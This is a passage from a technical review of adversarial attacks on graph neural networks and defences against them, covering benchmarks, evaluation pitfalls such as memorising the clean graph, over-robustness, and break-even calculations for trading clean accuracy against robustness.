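On average, the full method lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. Many models, including some designed to be robust, fell below the MLP at a budget of around 5%. Soft Median GDC did so only at a budget of at least 20%. This is strong evidence in its favour because the attack ran on the defence itself and the test nodes were new. The search runs the model many times, so an outside attacker limited to a few queries could not use it directly.

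Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used the search to attack randomised smoothing. With 5% of the edges changed, certified accuracy fell below the MLP's accuracy, although the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The certificates were still valid, but each one covers only changes to the graph it was computed on. If an attacker has already altered that graph, fewer correct predictions may qualify for a certificate, and checking ordinary accuracy would not reveal the problem.

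### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues instead tested attackers who do not know which model or defence is in use. Their benchmark includes over 453,000 experiments, covering seven attacks, six graphs and several recent defences (eight according to the abstract, nine in the main text). One attack, L¹D-RND, is a simple baseline that picks nodes by degree and features and changes their edges without using gradients or a surrogate model.

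The controls address two weaknesses of earlier tests. First, Ngo and colleagues tuned both the models under attack and the attackers' surrogates on clean data. Second, they took the number of neighbours into account when choosing targets, which the usual selection, dating from the Nettack paper, does not. Each set of 50 targets includes the ten correctly classified nodes with the most neighbours, the ten with the fewest, ten that the model was most sure of, ten it was least sure of, and ten chosen at random.

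GNNGuard did best of the defences on the three citation graphs, followed by GRAND. The table shows the percentage of targets that each model misclassified after an attacker changed one edge at prediction time.

| Graph | GCN, simple baseline | GCN, strongest attack | GNNGuard, simple baseline | GNNGuard, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.2 | 32.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Citeseer | 15.2 | 34.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
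| PubMed | 10.9 | 35.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The strongest attack does two to three times as much damage as the baseline against the GCN, but the baseline does about as well as any other attack against GNNGuard. Across three defended models and five budgets on these graphs, the baseline was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. Ngo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt recent progress in attacks. One would also expect this result from attacks that choose their edges to fool a different model.

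That may explain why GNNGuard leads this benchmark but was not among the defences that kept an advantage in the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues. It seems to help much less against attackers who know about it than against those who don't. Ngo and colleagues did run PRBCD directly on the defended models and found only marginal differences from the surrogate version. But they describe attacks built around a defence's core mechanism as outside the benchmark's scope, and GNNGuard's cut-off can hide the gradients that PRBCD relies on.

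The rankings change on Squirrel and Chameleon, where most edges join nodes of different classes. On undefended models, Nettack falls from first place on the citation graphs to second-last, while the simple baseline rises from last to near the top. RUNG, another defence, does best on these two graphs overall. GNNGuard misclassifies no targets on Chameleon under evasion, but only because it deletes every edge in the graph.

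This result looks better than it is, because the benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. A model that classifies 40% of nodes correctly and keeps those predictions under attack has a misclassification rate of zero, while a model that starts at 70% and loses a fifth of its correct predictions has a rate of 20%, even though it still classifies 56% of nodes correctly. Clean accuracy and a comparison with an MLP would make such a score easier to interpret, but the benchmark does not include an MLP among its undefended models.

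The benchmark gives several reasons to distrust earlier comparisons. Using a tuned model instead of a fixed one changed the success rate of SGA, a poisoning attack, by about 15 points on average. Tuning often made models more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but it made GraphSAGE more robust on PubMed. Most attacks also failed to scale, and only three attacks and two models finished within the 120-hour limit on ogbn-arxiv.

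### A model that remembers the clean graph

Evasion tests have a further problem if the test nodes are already in the training graph. Gosch and colleagues point out that a defender can then store the clean graph during training and use it for every prediction, whatever graph arrives later. If $f$ is any GNN, $A$ the stored adjacency matrix and $A'$ the attacked one, the defended model is

$$\tilde f(X, A') = f(X, A).$$

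Its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy at every budget. Since an attacker can always choose to change nothing, no model can do better under attack than on the clean graph, so this trivial model is also the best possible answer to the test if $f$ has the highest clean accuracy. It has learned nothing about telling false edges from genuine ones. (Gosch and colleagues describe replacing the stored features as well.)

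A model can reach nearly the same result without an explicit copy. Some researchers combined adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked graphs, with self-training, which works as follows:

1. Train a first model on the clean graph and the known labels.
2. Use its predictions as labels for all the other nodes, including the test nodes.
3. Train the final model on all of these labels while an attacker keeps changing the edges.

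The labels from the second step contain information from the clean edges. The final model can memorise which features go with which label and ignore the edges. GLNN benefits in the same way when its test nodes are in the training graph.

Gosch and colleagues demonstrated this with GPRGNN, a network that applies an MLP to each node's features and then learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance. On Cora, they let the attacker used in training change as many edges as the graph contains. They also trained a GPRGNN on a graph that excluded the test nodes. Both rows show accuracy under the PRBCD attack.

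| Test nodes | No attack | 25% of edges changed |
|---|---|---|
| In the training graph | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| Added after training | 79.9 | 66.3 |

The second model also trained against a weaker attack, with a 20% budget, so the two models differ in more than the missing test nodes. Still, the first model kept 81.4% accuracy when the attacker changed as many edges as the graph has, which is hard to explain unless it was ignoring the edges. The second result is less perfect but more useful, because it shows that adversarial training helped with new nodes, where an undefended GCN scored only 44.1% in the same test.

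A GCN that uses a stored copy of the clean graph and an MLP trained on the same predicted labels both expose this kind of memorisation. If either matches the defence at every budget, the test has not shown that the defence can handle new edges. An ordinary MLP trained only on the true labels does not expose the memorisation, because it usually has much lower clean accuracy than the defence.

Inductive testing also does not guarantee that a model uses the edges. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN without a limit on the changes at each node, it learned weights like those for a graph whose edges carry no information. In that case, the right comparison is an ordinary MLP.

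### An informative test of AN-GCN

AN-GCN learns from the clean graph and uses no edges after training, so it passes every evasion test on its training nodes. Gosch and colleagues do not discuss AN-GCN, but their argument applies to it, because a GCN with a stored copy of the clean graph would be equally immune. An evasion test with unchanged labels therefore cannot show whether generating node positions adds anything, but three other tests could.

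In the first test, a tester would remove some nodes and their edges, train the model, and then add the nodes back as new ones. Since AN-GCN cannot classify new nodes without retraining, the tester should either account for the computation needed for retraining or count the new nodes as failures.

The second test uses real changes, training a model on one snapshot of a real graph and testing it on a later one with up-to-date labels. Suppose AN-GCN starts with 82% accuracy and the correct label then changes for a tenth of the nodes. If its predictions stay the same and the changes are unrelated to its mistakes, its accuracy falls to $0.82 \times 0.9 = 73.8\%$, plus any nodes it previously got wrong whose new labels happen to match its predictions. Measured against the old labels, its accuracy would still be 82%. The comparison should include a GCN with the old edges, a GCN with the current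 edges, and an MLP, with and without an attacker's edges in the later snapshot.

The third is poisoning, where the tester would alter the graph and then train everything on it, including the generator, the discriminator and the starting copy of the eigenvectors. AN-GCN's published results under Metattack meet this condition, but an adaptive attack is still missing. Gradients may be unreliable for designing one. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that small changes to a graph made the gradients of its singular value decomposition very unstable, and AN-GCN relies on a similar decomposition. An evolutionary search would avoid gradients but would require retraining AN-GCN for every candidate. A practical start would be to take altered graphs designed to attack several other models and search from the most damaging one.

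The poisoning test also has to rule out that AN-GCN trains on the test labels. A tester could replace those labels with random ones before training and keep the true ones hidden. If AN-GCN then predicts the random labels well above chance, it was trained on them. Such a leak should be easy to detect, because neural networks can memorise random labels. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), a small GCN reached nearly 100% training accuracy on Cora with entirely random labels. High training accuracy therefore does not show that the training data were clean.

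### Signs of a misleading result

Readers can spot some problems from a paper's results or its description of the experiments. For example, the main results for KCES, SFR-GNN and Graph Agent Network all come from attacks designed for other models, so the results could be worse under adaptive attacks.

| Sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The attack chose its edges to harm a GCN or another defence | A borrowed attack may miss the defence's own weaknesses |
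| Elaborate attacks do no more damage than random or very simple ones | The defence may be hiding its gradients instead of resisting the attack |
| Accuracy rises as the budget grows | The attack is too weak, since an attacker can always leave part of the budget unused |
| Accuracy hardly moves even when the attacker may change most of the edges | The model may be ignoring the current edges |
| The GCN has default settings, or its accuracy comes from an older paper | Tuning alone could account for the defence's lead |
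| There is no MLP row | The edges may no longer be helping |
| The score counts only nodes classified correctly before the attack | A defence can hide a large loss of clean accuracy |
| The poisoning test uses one random seed | The altered edges against Pro-GNN at first worked only when the model trained with the same seed |

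## Weighing the accuracy lost against the robustness gained

A defence that lowers clean accuracy is worth using only if attacks are frequent or damaging enough. Suppose a defence loses $L$ points of accuracy on the clean graph compared with the alternative and gains $G$ points under attack. If an attacker has altered the graph with probability $\rho$, the expected benefit of the defence is $\rho G - (1-\rho)L$, which is zero at the break-even attack probability

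$$\rho^* = \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

At any higher probability, the defence has the higher expected accuracy.

### The break-even probability for AN-GCN

On clean Cora, Liu and colleagues reported 84.08% accuracy for GAT and 82.63% for AN-GCN, a loss of 1.45 points. With 10% of the edges changed, AN-GCN led by 4.25 points, so the break-even probability of such an attack is $1.45/(1.45+4.25)$, or about 25%. The table gives the break-even probabilities for the other budgets and for Citeseer, where the clean loss is 0.71 points.

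| Edges changed | Gain on Cora | Break-even on Cora | Gain on Citeseer | Break-even on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 65% | −0.59 | None |
| 10% | 4.25 | 25% | 0.92 | 44% |
| 15% | 9.87 | 13% | 1.21 | 37% |
| 20% | 19.77 | 7% | 9.87 | 7% |
| 25% | 22.82 | 6% | 9.00 | 7% |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends heavily on how strong an attack the defender expects. A defender who expects a mix of strengths can weight the loss or gain at each one by its probability and add up the results. If Cora has a 90% chance of being clean, a 5% chance of having 10% of its edges changed and a 5% chance of having 25% changed, AN-GCN's expected loss is 1.31 points and its expected gain is 1.35, so the two models are about level.

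The result is also sensitive to noise when the loss in clean accuracy is small. The two clean accuracies on Cora have spreads of 0.55 and 0.59 points. If the difference between them shifts by one combined spread, about 0.8 points, the 25% figure falls to 13% or rises to 35%.

These probabilities apply only to Metattack and to the clean graph on which Liu and colleagues measured the loss. An attack designed for AN-GCN could shrink the gain, and an extra loss of 4.25 points at the 10% budget would remove it. The clean loss also varies between graphs, as Citeseer shows.

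The figures also don't cover attacks made after training, which AN-GCN is intended to withstand. Liu and colleagues give no accuracy for GAT under such an attack, but a GAT with a stored copy of the clean graph would keep its 84.1% accuracy, which is higher than AN-GCN's at every attack probability.

### Choosing the baseline and pricing the errors

A defence should be compared with the best available alternative, and the candidates should include a tuned MLP. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced De2GNN, which deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, adds likely neighbours for nodes that have few, and combines the result with a second graph built from features. On Cora, its accuracy was 82.4% on the clean graph and 75.4% after Metattack added 25% false edges.

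A plain GCN scored 83.4% on the clean graph and 45.7% on the attacked graph, and De2GNN has higher expected accuracy than it when the probability of an attack is above 3%. GCN-Jaccard scored 84.6% and 72.3%, and De2GNN has higher expected accuracy than it only when that probability is above 41%. GCN-SVD matches the plain GCN at 33%, but GCN-Jaccard is more accurate than GCN-SVD on both graphs, so it is the better choice of the two here at any attack probability.

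Estimating the probability of an attack requires knowledge of the system. Bahi points out that real adversaries may not be able to rewrite arbitrary edges, although many published attacks assume they can, so robustness is a central concern in some applications and a more theoretical one in others.

Errors may also do more harm during an attack, because the attacker chooses the ones that benefit them. If a point of accuracy under attack is worth $w$ times as much as a point on the clean graph, the break-even probability becomes $L/(L+wG)$. Setting $w = 5$ lowers AN-GCN's break-even probability from 25% to 6%.

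### When the right label changes with the edges

A model that relies less on edges can also miss a change in a node's correct label when its links change, and clean accuracy does not measure this. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a paper on quantum computing that a GCN labels as physics. After computer-science papers cite it, the GCN changes the label to computer science, which the researchers treat as the new correct answer. An MLP would still predict physics because the paper's own words have not changed.

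Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, call this failure over-robustness, meaning that a classifier keeps its prediction after changes to the graph have changed the correct label. It is hard to know when the correct label changes on a real graph, so they generated graphs from the contextual stochastic block model, whose known probabilities determine the best possible classifier.

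Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with about four neighbours per node to match Cora. Two nodes were connected with probability $p = 0.63\%$ if they were in the same class and $q = 0.15\%$ if they were not. The researchers varied $K$, the distance between the two classes' feature means in standard deviations. With $K = 1$, the best classifier reached 68.4% accuracy from features alone and 91.7% with the edges. With $K = 5$, it reached 99.3% from features alone. They added 1,000 new nodes one at a time to each training graph and tested the models on them.

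If the two classes are equally large, the best classifier adds the same amount of evidence for every link:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{A})}{\Pr(\text{B})} = \text{feature evidence} + (n_A - n_B)\,\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the node's numbers of neighbours in each class. The last logarithm is 1.44, so each neighbour in class A multiplies the odds of A by about 4.2. A node with three neighbours in A, one in B and an uninformative feature has odds of about 18 to 1 for A. Two new links to class B make the odds even, and a third makes B about four times as likely as A. A classifier that still predicts A is now probably wrong.

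Changes of this size are common in robustness tests. With $K = 1$, adding one link to the other class changed the most likely label for 9% of nodes, and adding three changed it for 47%. Under the budget used in the original Nettack experiments, the target's degree plus two, the label changed for 99% of nodes. With stronger features ($K = 3$), it changed for 52% under the same budget.

### Measuring over-robustness

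Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes each prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree, and average over the nodes to get $R$. They then calculate $R_{\text{valid}}$ in the same way, but count only changes that leave the most likely class the same. Over-robustness is the remaining share:

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{valid}}}{R}.$$

Suppose a model's prediction for a node with four neighbours stays the same through four edge changes, but the node's most likely class switches at the third. Only the first two changes count as valid, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

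The table gives results for $K = 1$, where each attack could change as many edges as the target had neighbours. The weak attack links the target to the most similar nodes of the other class. The adaptive attack is a greedy attack related to PRBCD. It uses the gradients of the model under test, which an MLP and label propagation don't provide.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Over-robustness, weak attack | Over-robustness, Nettack | Over-robustness, adaptive attack |
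|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 64.6 | 30.7 | 28.4 | Not applicable |
| GCN | 81.2 | 25.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| GAT | 80.8 | 26.6 | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| Label propagation | 89.2 | 11.3 | 5.6 | Not applicable |
| GCN + label propagation | 87.6 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| MLP + label propagation | 89.3 | 15.2 | 10.2 | Not applicable |

No edge change can alter an MLP's prediction, so an MLP shows the most over-robustness that a fixed set of changes can reveal. The same is true of GLNN and AN-GCN once they are trained. This property gives all three models perfect scores in an evasion test, but it also means they fail to respond to genuine changes in the edges.

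The GCN does nearly as badly as the MLP under the weak attack because it reads its neighbours' features but not their labels. The new neighbours belong to the other class but look like the target, so the average barely moves. Label propagation uses the known labels directly. In the combined models, it starts from a matrix $Y$ that holds the known labels, and the network's predicted probabilities for all other nodes, and repeats

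$$F^{(t)} = \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,Y.$$

The first term brings in the current estimates of a node's neighbours, and the second pulls the result back towards the starting values. A link to a node with a known label therefore counts as evidence even if that node's features are misleading. Adding this step to the GCN reduced its over-robustness under all three attacks and raised its accuracy by 6.4 points.

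The large gain in accuracy depends on having many labels, and every node in these training graphs was labeled. On Cora, with only 20 labels per class, label propagation alone scored 13.0%, no better than guessing. Adding it to a GCN barely changed accuracy, which was 83.0% with it and 82.3% without.

### How serious is over-robustness?

The best classifier on these synthetic graphs treats every edge as if it arose naturally, but an attacker's edges did not. A fraudster who buys what honest customers buy is still a fraudster, so a classifier that keeps flagging him is right even if the new links make him look honest. Over-robustness does cause errors when genuine links change or when someone takes over an honest account. In the second case, the attacker wants the account to keep its good label, and Gosch and colleagues suggest label propagation as a defence.

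Strong attacks also reveal much less over-robustness. Under the adaptive attack, only 3.9% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness, and the models ranked in much the same order whether or not the measure was corrected for changed labels. Under weak attacks, the order could change completely. When an attack added random links to the other class, label propagation ranked as the least robust model on the ordinary measure but as the most robust on the corrected measure for $K \le 0.5$.

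The evidence from real graphs is suggestive. On Cora-ML, the GCN's median prediction for papers with a single neighbour withstood more than ten added links to papers of another class. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the predictions that withstand the most added links are over-robust, but they could not check this because nobody knows when those papers' labels should have changed. A second synthetic model, in which a few nodes have very many links, as in many real networks, gave similar results to the first.

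The researchers also prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when a model classifies a newly added node. If robustness counts only changes that leave the most likely class the same, the best possible classifier is also perfectly robust. This result depends on that definition. In the two-class example with four neighbours, false edges never change the node's true class, but averaging over neighbours is more accurate without an attack, and ignoring the edges is more accurate when two or more are false. A defender who cannot tell false edges from genuine ones still has to choose between the two methods.

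### How averages hide who pays

A defence can have high average accuracy and still classify some nodes poorly. Fang and colleagues compared the accuracy on nodes with five or fewer neighbours to the average over all test nodes. The table shows the results after Metattack added 25% false edges.

| Method | Cora, all | Cora, five or fewer | Citeseer, all | Citeseer, five or fewer | PubMed, all | PubMed, five or fewer |
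|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.7 | 44.0 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 72.3 | 71.4 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| GCN-SVD | 64.5 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| De2GNN | 75.4 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 84.7 | 84.9 |

The differences look small partly because most nodes in these graphs have few neighbours, so these nodes dominate the average. If they make up 80% of Citeseer, GCN-SVD's accuracy of 60.2% on them implies about 72.6% on the rest, a gap of 12 points. On PubMed, however, GCN-SVD and De2GNN do slightly better on nodes with few neighbours.

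Fang and colleagues describe the lower accuracy on nodes with few neighbours as a structural bias in current defences. But a group with lower accuracy may still benefit more from being defended. On Cora, GCN-SVD lowers accuracy on these nodes by 9.1 points on the clean graph and raises it by 20.1 points under attack, so it improves their expected accuracy once the probability of attack exceeds 31%. If nodes with few neighbours again make up 80% of the graph, the threshold for the better-connected nodes is 44%, even though their accuracy under attack is higher.

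De2GNN's own results may flatter it, because Fang and colleagues tuned its thresholds and left the other defences at their default settings.

Overall accuracy can hide a larger loss on rare classes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 accounts are fraudulent and a GNN catches 160 of them. If an edge-free classifier catches only 60 and makes no other new mistakes, overall accuracy falls by just one point, but the number of frauds caught falls by almost two-thirds. The break-even calculation should use the share of frauds caught, or the money lost, instead of overall accuracy.

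### Retraining and late evidence

Designs also differ in how much work it takes to keep them up to date. AN-GCN needs retraining for every new account, both to learn about the new node and because adding it shifts the noise intervals. These lie symmetrically around zero, so one more node moves every existing centre by half an interval's width, onto the boundary between two old intervals. Without retraining, a centre would no longer identify which of two nodes to generate. Keeping the old centres and adding one at the end would avoid this, but the eigenvectors and the size of every generated row would still change.

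A plain GNN can use a new link in its next prediction. Such a link may be the first sign of fraud, for example when an account with an ordinary profile starts sending money to a known fraudster. GLNN never receives that link as input, even if its teacher is retrained.

*Chasing Label Shifters* (2026) gives some evidence that recent changes in links are informative. It finds that, in graphs that change over time, shifts in a node's features and neighbourhood help distinguish nodes whose labels change from nodes whose labels stay the same. These shifts remained useful even when the researchers replaced half of the edges in each snapshot at random, though an attacker would choose edges more carefully.

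The break-even calculation can also account for evidence that arrives after training. Suppose 1% of nodes change class each week, GAT follows every change at once, and AN-GCN gets all of these nodes wrong until it is next retrained. With weekly retraining, AN-GCN loses another 0.5 points of accuracy on average, both on the clean graph and under attack. For the 10% attack on Cora, $L$ rises from 1.45 to 1.95 and $G$ falls from 4.25 to 3.75, so the break-even probability rises from 25% to 34%.

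If AN-GCN retrains only every 13 weeks, it loses an extra 6.5 points of accuracy on average. GAT is then more accurate even under attack at that budget, so AN-GCN is the less accurate choice however likely an attack is. Retraining more often reduces the loss, but each new training graph gives an attacker another chance to poison it.

### Matching the design to the conditions

The most useful first step is to establish which edges an outsider can change. If there are only a few, the defender may not need to give up any accuracy. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) describes a method that takes a set of "fragile" edges and a budget for changing them, and calculates whether any permitted change could alter a given prediction. The defender can then review only the predictions that fail the check.

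In the table, "strong features" means that a tuned MLP comes close to the best GNN on the clean graph. If several rows apply, the defender should test each suggested design.

| Who can change edges, and when | Graph, features and rate of change | Favoured design | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | Any | Ordinary GNN | With almost no chance of attack, any loss of clean accuracy is wasted |
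| Outsiders, but only a few known edges | Any | Ordinary GNN with verified predictions | The defender can calculate the worst case for the exposed edges |
| Outsiders, only after training | Fixed set of nodes whose labels rarely change | Ordinary GNN on a stored copy of the trusted graph | It is immune and loses no clean accuracy, and AN-GCN's generated positions have no proven advantage over it |
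| Outsiders, only after training | New nodes, strong features | Edge-free prediction with an MLP or GLNN | It is immune, classifies new nodes at once and gives up little accuracy |
| Outsiders, before training as well | Strong features | MLP trained on features and labels alone | False edges cannot reach it, whereas they could reach GLNN through its teacher |
| Outsiders, before training as well | High homophily, informative features, valuable edges | Purification with GCN-Jaccard or KCES | False edges tend to join dissimilar nodes, and neither method needs a clean graph |
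| Outsiders, only after training | Genuine links change quickly, trusted older snapshot available | Purification with GPR-GAE | It learns from the snapshot and can still use new links |
| Outsiders, at any time | High homophily, many neighbours per node | Limited influence, for example Soft Median | The attacker has to add many edges to outweigh the genuine ones |
| Outsiders, at any time | Low homophily, valuable edges | Limited influence, with separate weights for a node's own features | Filters based on similarity could delete the useful edges |
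| Outsiders, at any time | Labels change quickly with links, many known labels | Limited influence plus label propagation | Edge-free designs miss the change, while known labels provide evidence that features may not |
| Outsiders, at any time | Weak features, few neighbours per node | Controls on who can create links | A few false edges can outnumber the genuine ones, and the features cannot correct the error |
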